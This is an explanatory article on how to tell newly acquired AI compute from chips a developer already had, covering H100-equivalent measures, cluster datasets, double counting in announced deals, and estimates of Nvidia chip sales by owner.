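# Telling new AI compute from the reallocation of chips a developer already has

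## What counts as new compute and what counts as reallocation

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on large numbers of specialised chips, whose capacity is called "compute". Researchers try to track how much compute exists and who has it, because both affect how fast AI develops. Much of their evidence comes from announcements that a developer has opened a data centre or doubled its capacity. The developer may have bought chips, which is an acquisition because they come from outside the company. Or it may have moved chips from another building, taken them from another team, or renamed hardware that had been running for a year. These changes are reallocation, because the developer already had the chips.

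### Chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and the later GB200. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are also AI chips. A site is a data centre or campus at one location. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work as one system, and a site may hold several clusters.

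Much of the public data comes from one research group, Epoch AI. Its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) requires a cluster to be on one continuous campus, without significant physical separation, but companies can give one name to several sites. Amazon, for example, uses "Project Rainier" for a set of data centres that serve the AI developer Anthropic, so news that Rainier has grown does not identify which site grew.

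Chips differ a great deal in power, which makes a bare count misleading. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines through each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic that AI work now commonly uses:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. On this scale, one GPU in a GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), a seventh-generation TPU as about 2.3, and a Trainium2 as roughly 0.66.

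H100e is based on specifications on paper, and real workloads can run well below them. Definitions also vary. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses a measure that multiplies operations by the number of bits in each. Epoch AI thinks the choice rarely matters, because a chip can usually perform twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Confusing the number of chips with H100e is a more serious mistake. An owner that scraps 100,000 H100s and buys 50,000 GB200s has half as many chips but about 26% more computing capacity.

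### Owners and users

The owner is the company that controls the chips, and the user is the developer or team whose work runs on them. Epoch AI uses "owner" to mean the owner of the hardware, which may be neither the owner of the building nor the company that rents the machines on a long contract. Ownership can still be somewhat unclear, because outside investors hold part of some data centres, and Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* on chip ownership that its attributions follow no strict legal or financial test.

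Most of the world's AI chips are used by a different company, or at least a different department, from the one that owns them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had access to perhaps 1.6 million. A statement that "Google's compute" rose could refer to the company or the laboratory, and the laboratory's compute can rise even when the company has bought no new chips.

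Epoch AI estimates chip sales first, then divides them among owners. For Google and Meta, it then divides the owner's chips among users. The figures for owners and users are therefore not independent, because an error in the sales estimate would affect both.

### Events that look alike from outside

A purchase from a chip vendor is a clear case of new compute. It increases both the owner's stock (all the AI chips it has at a given date) and the world's.

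Relocation means that the owner moves chips from one site to another. In a reassignment, the chips stay in their racks but start running someone else's work. In both cases, the receiving site or team can truthfully say it has more compute than before, but the owner's total stock is unchanged.

Readers can also count chips twice when clusters merge or companies change their names. Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, then built one of 100,000 in late 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it is unclear whether Meta expanded the smaller clusters or merged them into the large one. If all three are separate, they hold 148,000 H100s. If the large cluster includes both smaller ones, the total is 100,000, only 52,000 more than Meta had already announced. Similarly, the developer xAI became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it, and a reader could mistake the two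 names for separate developers.

Renting is harder to classify because a rental contract can cover existing chips or lead to new ones being installed, and you can't tell which from the word "rent" in a press release. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre of about 280,000 H100e that was already running, so the deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's total. Anthropic also rents Amazon's Rainier campus in Indiana, but Amazon built that campus for Anthropic and filled it with about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, so that rental presumably came with new hardware.

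A corporate merger can give a company more compute without adding any to the world's total. When SpaceX acquired xAI, it took over data centres that Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership estimated at about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI continued to list those chips under xAI to avoid an artificial jump in its ownership data. A second-hand sale has the same effect on a smaller scale, except that the seller continues to operate with fewer chips.

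| Event | What an outsider may notice | Owner's stock | World's stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase from a chip vendor | A site opens or fills up | Rises | Rises |
| Relocation | A site opens while another thins out | Same | Same |
| Reassignment | A team reports more capacity | Same | Same |
| Renaming or merging of clusters | A new or larger name appears | Same | Same |
| Renting of chips already in service | A developer reports more capacity | Same | Same |
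| Corporate merger | The buyer reports chips it never ordered | Rises for the buyer | Same |
| Second-hand sale | The buyer's site fills up | Rises for the buyer, falls for the seller | Same |

The last two rows show why calling chips "new" is unclear without saying what they are new to. Chips can be new to a site, a user, an owner or the world, and the same delivery can be new in one of these senses but not in another.

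### The stock identity

Chips enter an owner's stock by acquisition and leave it by retirement, which covers chips that the owner scraps, sells or switches off for good. Over any period, then:

stock at the end = stock at the start + acquisitions − retirements

and, with the terms rearranged:

acquisitions = change in stock + retirements

This equation has no term for relocation. It covers all the owner's sites, so moving a chip from one to another does not change the total. An equation for a single site would need such a term, because the site's count changes with deliveries from outside, transfers to and from the owner's other sites, and retirements. Even an exact count of one site therefore cannot show how many chips the owner acquired. The observer also needs counts from the other sites and a rough estimate of how many chips the owner retired.

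Both counts also have to treat chips in storage the same way. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, at one time needed about three months to install hardware after delivery. If an observer counts only chips in operation, a batch that arrived in December and began running in March looks as if it was bought in the new year.

The identity can also be applied to real figures from CoreWeave, which disclosed that it had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, 53,000 at the end of 2023 and 250,000 at the end of 2024. The fleet grew by 36,000 in 2023, but Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave had retired about half of its 2022 fleet that year, so it put the additions at about 44,200. It calculated this figure by dividing 65 megawatts of new capacity by 1,472 watts per chip. The identity gives nearly the same answer, since 36,000 plus half of 17,000 is 44,500. For 2024 Epoch AI assumed no retirements, so the additions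 equal the growth in the fleet, 197,000.

The totals come from CoreWeave, but the retirements are Epoch AI's guess, which raises the 2023 additions by nearly a quarter. In 2024, the additions would have gone up by only about 4% even if CoreWeave had thrown out every remaining chip from 2022. Epoch AI similarly leaves retirements out of its worldwide sales figures because stocks have grown so fast that old chips make up a small part of the total. That seems right for the world as a whole, but it is less safe for a single owner, who may clear out an old building in the same month that a new one opens.

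### An invented example with two sites

Suppose that a company has one site, A, with 100,000 H100s. It opens a second, B, with 60,000 H100s and 40,000 GB200s. Around the same time the count at A falls to 50,000 H100s. (The company and all the numbers are invented.)

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100s at Site A | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| H100s at Site B | 0 | 60,000 |
| GB200s at Site B | 0 | 40,000 |
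| All chips | 100,000 | 150,000 |

An observer who sees only the opening of Site B will report 100,000 new chips. Whether that is right depends on what happened to the 50,000 H100s that left Site A.

If the company moved them to B, they account for 50,000 of the 60,000 H100s there. The company bought the other 10,000 H100s and the 40,000 GB200s, which makes 50,000 new chips. This is consistent with the identity, because the stock rose by 50,000 and the company retired no chips.

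If the company scrapped the 50,000 chips, all 100,000 chips at B came from outside and are new. The company's stock again rose by 50,000, because it added 100,000 chips and retired 50,000. Mixed cases fall in between. If the company scrapped 20,000 and moved 30,000, it bought the other 70,000 chips at B.

The visible total is 150,000 in every one of these cases, so an observer can't tell them apart by counting chips at the two sites. The observer needs other evidence, such as a record of purchases or of what happened to the old machines. Even the figure of 100,000 depends on the assumption that the 50,000 H100s still at Site A are the ones that were there before. If the company had replaced those as well, with identical models, the count would be the same but all 150,000 chips would be new.

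The gap between the two stories is narrower in H100e. The 40,000 GB200s come to 101,200 H100e, which brings new capacity to 111,200 H100e if the H100s moved and 161,200 if the company scrapped them. The larger estimate is about 1.45 times the smaller, rather than double, as it is when counting chips, because the most powerful chips, the GB200s, are new in either case.

### A lower bound by chip type

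The GB200s are beyond dispute because the company had none before. That reasoning extends to any type of chip. The identity holds for each type separately:

acquisitions of a type = change in the owner's total of that type + retirements of that type

The number of chips retired cannot be negative, so the increase in an owner's total of one chip type is the minimum number of new chips of that type it acquired. If the total fell, the minimum is zero. In the example, the company went from 100,000 to 110,000 H100s and from none to 40,000 GB200s, so it acquired at least 10,000 H100s and 40,000 GB200s.

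Adding those minimums gives 50,000, the same minimum as the overall total gives. Counting by type is more useful when one type declines. If Site A had closed, with Site B as before, the company would have 100,000 chips both before and after, and the overall total would be consistent with no purchases. But the number of H100s would have fallen by 40,000 and the number of GB200s would have risen by 40,000, so at least 40,000 chips would be new.

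The bound is reliable only if the count covers all of the company's sites. If the company had a third site that nobody knew about, the GB200s could have come from there. Launch dates make this a little less of a concern, because Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024, so no owner can have had a large stock of them much before then. Chips that are new only to the owner, such as those acquired in a merger or bought second-hand, also count toward the bound. The bound doesn't help when the chip type stays the same and the total itself is in doubt, as with Meta's three H100 clusters.

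### Why forecasters care

Developers can keep acquiring new compute for as long as manufacturers make chips and somebody pays for them, but reallocation ends when no chips are left to move. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world's stock had stopped growing then and the two had taken over every other chip, their compute would have grown five- to sevenfold. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025 alone. At that pace, the two developers would take over all the remaining chips in less than a year and a half.

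The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, and Epoch AI expects the leading developers to have room to increase their share of it for a few years. After that, their growth would depend much more directly on how many chips the world makes. Forecasts often combine both sources of growth. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, about tenfold from a larger world stock and about fourfold from a larger share of it.

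## Announcements and lists of clusters

Most of what the public knows about AI clusters comes from the companies that own or rent them, through press releases, technical papers and remarks to investors. Researchers collect these announcements into lists. Adding up the entries can count the same chips more than once, because a company may announce a cluster when planning, opening and expanding it, and each announcement can become a separate entry.

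### How researchers compile a list

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the list that Epoch AI now maintains as its GPU Clusters dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and found more than 20,000 websites. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from these, and removing duplicates left about 2,500 possible clusters. They then checked the candidates by hand and added others from existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. Top500 entries usually list processor cores, so they divided that figure by the number of cores in each chip to get the number of chips.

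Because Pilz and colleagues grouped candidates by name, a cluster with two names could appear twice in the dataset. This is a particular risk when a developer rents its machines. xAI trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud, and the dataset has an Oracle cluster of H100s that fits the description, but they found no confirmation that it was the same one. If xAI had announced the cluster under a different name, the dataset might well have included both entries.

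Dates are also approximate. Most are the date when somebody first reported that a cluster existed, which is probably a few weeks to a few months late. Chips that look new in March may have been running since December.

### When an upgrade becomes a new entry

Each entry describes a cluster at one point in time. Epoch AI adds another entry if an upgrade raises the cluster's performance by more than 20% or changes most of its chips. A cluster that grows from 10,000 H100s to 13,000 therefore has two entries, and a reader who adds them gets 23,000. If the cluster grows only to 11,500, Epoch AI doesn't add an entry for the upgrade, so the list omits the extra 1,500 chips.

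Epoch AI links the phases through two fields. "Builds Upon" points to the earlier phase, and "Superseded by" points to the later phase once it is running. Of 482 entries, 29 have a "Builds Upon" link and 30 have a "Superseded by" link.

Three other fields affect a total:

- "Status" separates existing, planned and decommissioned clusters. "Existing" means that Epoch AI believes more than 80% of the GPUs are available for training, so an existing cluster may still lack almost a fifth of its chips.
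- "Possible duplicate" marks a chance of more than 20% that two entries describe the same cluster. Epoch AI puts the mark on the entry it knows less about, so that users can drop that one and keep the other.
- "Single cluster?" is "Yes" if the source clearly implies one connected system on one campus. Otherwise it is "No" or "Unclear".

### Which entries to drop before adding

Epoch AI recommends a processed download that leaves out low-certainty rumours, possible duplicates and clusters not known to be in one place. But the filter for its standard analysis keeps decommissioned clusters, and it also keeps earlier phases because it has no condition on "Superseded by". These entries are useful for studying how clusters have grown, since every phase is a data point, but including them when adding up chips makes the total too high.

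Pilz and colleagues started with 825 entries. They removed 99 that fell outside their definition (most were too small), 92 possible duplicates, 36 that were not clearly single clusters, 15 with low certainty and 113 that were only planned, which left 470. When they calculated totals for a given date, they also left out any entry whose successor had begun running. The planned clusters would have added 920,000 H100s to the 830,000 H100s and H200s (a later version of the H100) in confirmed clusters.

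For one owner's stock at a given date, the treatment should be roughly this:

| Entry | Treatment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | Drop | The chips may not exist yet |
| Decommissioned | Drop from the closing date | The cluster no longer runs |
| Superseded | Drop once the later phase runs | The later entry describes the whole upgraded cluster |
| Possible duplicate | Drop | Another entry probably has the better data |
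| Certainty below "Likely" | Drop | The cluster may be a rumour |
| Single cluster "No" or "Unclear" | Check by hand | The chips may be real but spread over several sites |

The last row differs from the approach of Pilz and colleagues, who left out 30,000 H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, because they weren't sure that the probable owner, the developer DeepSeek, kept them in one place. That is reasonable for a ranking of clusters, but the chips count toward the owner's stock wherever they are. Keeping such entries risks double counting, because a figure for several sites may include a site that already has an entry.

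### Whether the list would reveal a move

None of the fields records where a cluster's chips came from. "Builds Upon" comes closest, but it links phases of the same cluster. If an owner ships 20,000 H100s to a cluster with a different name, the list gains an entry for them, and the old entry still includes them until somebody learns that they were moved. When an owner replaces 10,000 A100s (the generation before the H100) with H100s, Epoch AI can mark the old entry as superseded, but that doesn't show whether the A100s were scrapped or moved to another of the owner's buildings.

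The table behind Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by sector* has a column for decommissioning dates, so a reader could look for an owner that closed a cluster shortly before opening another with the same number and type of chips. A match would suggest that the chips had been moved, but would not prove it. The search would also miss many moves, because only 284 of the 482 entries name an owner and only 283 give the main chip type. A researcher who knew about a move could mention it in the free-text notes, but only 88 entries have any.

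### What 10–20% coverage means for one owner

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity as of early 2025. Its 1.2 million chips are 9–12.5% of estimated total production, which is 9.6 to 13.1 million. A comparison with the reported stocks of eight large companies gives about 14–16%. Both comparisons are rough. The production estimate for H100s alone ranges from 2.5 to 4.5 million, and Pilz and colleagues say that nobody can verify the companies' figures.

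Some of the gap is deliberate. Companies may keep quiet so that competitors have to guess, or announce only their largest clusters. Epoch AI also leaves out small clusters, and its minimum for systems built after 2024 is the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

It is tempting to take an owner's listed chips and divide by 15%, but the results are terrible:

| Owner | H100s in the dataset | Divided by 15% | Public claim or estimate |
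| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 149,000 | 993,000 | 350,000 |
| Google | 8,000 | 53,000 | 170,000 (2024 only) |
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 180,000 |

Low coverage also undermines the lower bound by chip type, which needs a count of all the owner's sites. The dataset included only 118,000 of Microsoft's estimated 475,000 to 855,000 H100s. If a new Microsoft cluster of 100,000 H100s had appeared on the list, every chip in it could have come from clusters the list had missed.

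### Meta's H100 clusters

Pilz and colleagues seem to have counted Meta's three H100 clusters separately, since their figure of 149,000 H100s matches two clusters of 24,576 plus one of 100,000. Epoch AI does not know whether the largest cluster absorbed the other two. If it did, the dataset covers 29% of Meta's H100s rather than 43%.

The 100,000 figure is a minimum. Meta (2024) announced the two smaller clusters in March 2024. Later that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100,000 H100 AI GPUs", as Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs* reported. Meta (2025) then described a single cluster of 129,000 H100s, presumably the same one. With the newer figure, the total is about 178,000 if the two smaller clusters are separate from it and 129,000 if they were merged into it.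 Counting the 100,000 and the 129,000 as different clusters would raise the total to as much as 278,000. Epoch AI's rule could produce that mistake, because an expansion from 100,000 to 129,000 is large enough for a new entry.

Evidence about the buildings makes the total that assumes separate clusters somewhat more likely. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*, which summarises a talk about Meta's network, describes a 24,000-GPU cluster that filled a whole building after Meta had removed all the other servers. The larger cluster covers five buildings, and Meta says it emptied five production data centres to make room for it. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, reports that this meant moving thousands of racks out of facilities that were serving live workloads. Meta is unlikely to have emptied a building full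 of H100s to install more H100s, so the two older clusters were probably somewhere else.

It doesn't settle the matter, because Meta could have moved the older H100s into the emptied buildings. Meta has also written that it "went from 4K to 24K to 129K-GPU clusters", which is consistent with either explanation. If the older chips did move, about 80,000 of the 129,000 were additional to the two earlier clusters. Even those 80,000 may not have been newly bought, since Meta was aiming for 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and so had, or would soon have, many others it could use.

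### Deployed, installing and announced chips

A second public list, in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs up to 1 July 2026. Air Street Press separates chips that are deployed, chips that an operator is installing and chips that somebody has only announced. For systems that combine Nvidia's Grace processors with Blackwell GPUs, such as the GB200, the three counts are:

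| Stage | Grace-Blackwell GPUs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed | 100,128 | 5% |
| Installing | 308,640 | 15% |
| Announced | 1.66 million | 80% |

A headline figure of two million would be about twenty times what was running. The stages also help readers avoid mistaking a finished installation for a new order. When the developer Mistral's 13,800-GPU cluster in France went live, the deployed count rose and the installing count fell.

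Air Street Press lists chips under the company that owns or operates them and does not count them again under a tenant. For example, the cloud company Nscale has committed 200,000 GB300 GPUs to Microsoft, and these should appear only once. A change of tenant therefore does not change the total. A move to another site is harder to detect, because the stages describe how far a project has progressed, not where its chips came from.

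This list is no more complete than the other. It has 460,904 deployed GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, little more than half of what Pilz and colleagues counted over a year earlier. Its figure for Meta is 49,152, the size of the two older clusters. The six largest deployments that Air Street Press names add up to roughly 405,000. That leaves about 56,000 for everyone else, so the total cannot include Meta's cluster of 129,000. The two lists therefore differ threefold on Meta's H100s for reasons unrelated to purchases. Agreement between them is weak confirmation, since both draw on company announcements and the Top500.

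### OpenAI's 26 gigawatts

Air Street Press also adds up the computing capacity that developers have contracted, measured in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. OpenAI's total is 26 GW, made up of 10 GW of Nvidia systems, 6 GW of AMD chips and 10 GW of custom chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

The three deals are for different vendors' chips, so no chip appears in two of them. But OpenAI may not take all 26 GW. According to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs*, people were talking about a total of 17 GW over the next few years after the Nvidia and AMD deals. The Broadcom deal followed a week later. Either OpenAI wanted much more than people had thought, or some of these commitments will replace others.

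The chip deals very probably overlap with OpenAI's data-centre deals, because the chips have to be housed in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers, so it took control of hardware* describes OpenAI's agreement with Oracle to develop 4.5 GW of data centres at several American sites. Adding that to the chip deals' 26 GW gives 30.5 GW. But Briefly's *Stargate isn't big enough yet to make OpenAI-AMD-Nvidia work* reproduces a comment piece that names Oracle as a partner that will help OpenAI deploy AMD's chips, and describes Nvidia selling GPUs to companies like Oracle, which rent them to OpenAI. The combined total is still 26 GW if chips from the three deals fill all of Oracle's sites, and reaches 30.5 GW only if Oracle fills them entirely with other chips.

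Nvidia's deal may overlap with site announcements even more directly. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors the partnership covers data centres as well as chips, at $50–60 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI also hopes to build a 10 GW data centre in Ohio. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* puts the debt for it at up to $500 billion, and reports that Nvidia might guarantee half of that in return for chip purchases and other considerations. The debt comes to up to $50 billion per gigawatt, so it probably pays for chips too. The 10 GW of Nvidia systems in the earlier deal could be going to Ohio, in which case the two announcements describe the same capacity, or the Ohio site could be in addition to that deal.

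Air Street Press avoids this problem in its 26 GW total by adding only the chip deals. The problem is harder to avoid when adding up money. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put OpenAI's commitments at $1.15 trillion, including $90 billion for AMD's chips and $300 billion for Oracle's cloud. If Oracle buys some of those AMD chips and rents them to OpenAI, the rent already covers the chips' cost, so the total counts them twice.

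The safest way to total such deals is to add either chips or sites, never both. One practical advantage of using sites is that satellite images and power records can show whether they have been built.

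## Chip sales and deliveries

Chip sales are the most direct evidence of new compute because a vendor such as Nvidia earns revenue when it sells a chip, but not when the buyer later moves that chip to another building or team. If a developer's capacity doubles while the company that owns its chips is buying very few, the extra chips probably came from elsewhere in that company.

Vendor sales figures miss second-hand purchases, which add chips to an owner's stock without giving the vendor any revenue. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that when critics questioned how long AI chips last, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed to a resale market that sends older chips to other data centres. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but if it is true, some owners have acquired chips that no vendor recorded as sales to them.

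A bigger problem is that vendors rarely publish how many chips they sell or who buys them. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, but outsiders have to estimate the rest.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales in four steps:

1. Start with the revenue that Nvidia reports for "Compute", which is data-centre revenue without networking equipment. In the year to January 2025 it was $102.3 billion.
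2. Take off 1–5% for software and cloud services.
3. Split the rest by chip type, mostly from remarks that Nvidia's executives made to investors.
4. Divide each type's revenue by its estimated average price.

For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips brought in about $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025. At $33,000–42,000 for each GPU in a GB200 system, that is roughly 260,000–330,000 GPUs. Epoch AI repeats this kind of calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range, then reports the median and a 90% interval.

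The prices come from press reports and analysts, and they vary by year:

| Chip | Estimated average price |
| --- | --- |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 (for China), 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| GB200, per GPU | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300, per GPU | $38,000–49,000 |

Part of the uncertainty arises because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone. But other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the servers, so the effect on Nvidia's average price is probably much smaller. Epoch AI made its price ranges wide enough to allow for this effect.

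Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's shipments can be checked against figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that through October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. (His slide listed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is about 2% below Huang's in number of chips but about 7% below in H100e, because it undercounts Blackwells, which are more powerful than Hoppers.

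The match for Hopper is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its model use higher prices than intended. With the bug fixed, the model estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia seemed to have sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. The Blackwell figure is probably the better test.

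### Chips that Google and Amazon design themselves

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and perhaps 90% of the custom processor revenue came from Google, which implies that Google spent around $12 billion.

TPUs have no published price, so Epoch AI estimates what each one costs Broadcom to make and adds a profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $5,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $12,500.

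The calculation depends heavily on which TPUs Google was buying at the time. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, partly because it now thought Google had switched to newer models faster, its estimate of the computing capacity of all TPUs rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5%.

Through 2025, TPUs apparently all went to Google, so an estimate of TPU sales was also an estimate of Google's acquisitions. The owner is becoming harder to identify from sales because Anthropic has placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom for its own TPUs.

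Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to count this way, because Amazon designs them and doesn't sell them to outside customers. Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips mainly from data centres that used them, and got about 2.5 million. Amazon then told investors that it had "landed" 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.1 million too high.

### Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers

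Nvidia sells to many companies, so the total has to be split. The largest buyers are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia does not say how much each one buys, but it often gives investors a combined share of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI collected these statements and worked out which companies each one probably covers:

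| Quarter ending | Share of data-centre revenue | Companies probably covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | About 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | About 50% | The same four |
| April 2025 | Just under 50% | The same four |
| July 2025 | About 50% | The same four |
| January 2026 | Slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

The last row includes another large buyer, Meta, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. If Meta accounted for a tenth or more of the revenue, the other four buyers' share had fallen to about 40%. Nvidia did say that its other customers had led growth in that quarter.

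Epoch AI uses two sets of estimates to split the combined share. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five companies made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a figure it chose to be consistent with Bloomberg's. The scaled counts therefore support Bloomberg's figures on how the buyers compare with each other, but they don't provide independent evidence of the buyers' combined share.

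Bloomberg's percentages are shares of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming chips. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI divides each share by 0.88. Meta's average of 9.5% across the two sources becomes about 11% of data-centre revenue.

The resulting shares for 2024 don't fit what Nvidia said about 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 37% between them and Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four cloud companies had less than 45%. Nvidia said they made up about 50% in 2025, which means their share must have risen by at least five percentage points. Epoch AI adjusted the figures until they roughly matched all of Nvidia's statements. It also raised Meta's share because Meta's capital expenditure had grown.

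| Owner | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | About 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | About 9% |
| Google | 8% | About 9% |
| Oracle | About 5% | 7–8% |

Even after the adjustment, the four cloud companies' rounded shares add up to 46–47% in 2025, which only roughly matches "about 50%". The final quarter lowers the average slightly because Epoch AI reduced all five shares for that quarter so that they totalled 53%.

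Large buyers also pay less per chip, so a company with 21% of the revenue gets slightly more than 21% of the chips. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at about 50% and *d* at 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips per dollar than they would at the average price. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

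### How far to trust one owner's share

Epoch AI thinks it can mostly rule out a share of 5% or less for Amazon or Google in 2025, and it considers 15% unlikely. A 15% share would mean three times as many chips as a 5% share.

One of Oracle's sites provides a rough check on its share. At 7–8%, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Its largest project, the campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e by September, so about half of Oracle's purchases would have gone there, which is plausible. A share of 5% is also possible, and would mean that about three-quarters of the purchases went to Abilene.

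The estimates of what each company owns carry forward these errors. Epoch AI puts Meta's Nvidia chips at 1.84 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.42 to 2.37 million, and Google's at 1.23 million, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.58 million. Epoch AI points out that Meta probably has the larger Nvidia fleet even though the intervals overlap, because if Nvidia sold more chips than the model assumes, both companies' figures are too low.

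A more serious limitation is that the method may not show when a company bought its chips. In Epoch AI's table of "quarterly acquisitions" by owner and chip type, the figures for hyperscalers' Nvidia chips are an estimate of Nvidia's total sales multiplied by each company's estimated share. If Nvidia's sales rose 20% in a quarter when Google bought nothing, the table would still show Google buying 20% more than before, unless Epoch AI had learned of the pause and changed Google's share.

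Epoch AI uses different methods for two owners, estimating xAI's chips from the capacity of its data centres and CoreWeave's mainly from what the company discloses about its fleet and power. For xAI, the acquisition table therefore mostly follows the dates when sites came online, so using it to check whether the chips at those sites were newly bought would be circular.

### Who takes delivery

Nvidia often sells chips to companies that assemble servers, and the servers then go to the company that will run them. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, so a chip can count as sold while it is still in an assembler's factory.

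The customer figures in Nvidia's regulatory filings are also hard to use, because Nvidia reports the share of revenue from its largest customers without naming them, and many are assemblers. Around 20% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from those customers was for end buyers in the United States and Europe.

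Nvidia itself estimates its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources, according to its annual report. The hyperscaler shares are presumably estimated the same way, so they are based on better information than an outsider's guess but aren't exact counts.

Some chips never reach the expected buyer. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. A sales record would list the missing chips under Megaspeed, wherever they are now.

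Customs declarations and bills of lading (documents that a carrier issues for its cargo) record shipments rather than revenue, so they could in principle help to trace deliveries. They would be less useful if the named recipient were an assembler or a freight company rather than the chips' final user. Tying a shipment to OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder still, because both rent nearly all their chips, which somebody else would normally import. An import record also doesn't prove that the chips are newly bought, because a company that moves its own servers between countries may have to declare them too.

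### The lag between sale and use

Chips start working some time after they are sold. An assembler may still need to build the servers, and the owner needs a building with enough power to run them. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of its totals because nobody has bought it yet.

Epoch AI models the deployment lag as 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a median of about one, but says detailed evidence is scarce. By late 2025, CoreWeave had cut its installation time from three months to weeks. The lag can also grow suddenly. In early 2025, overheating in GB200 racks reportedly delayed many installations by months, although cloud companies had already received the hardware.

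The global gap between chips sold and chips running is large. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that, allowing for a one-quarter lag, about 16 million were running.

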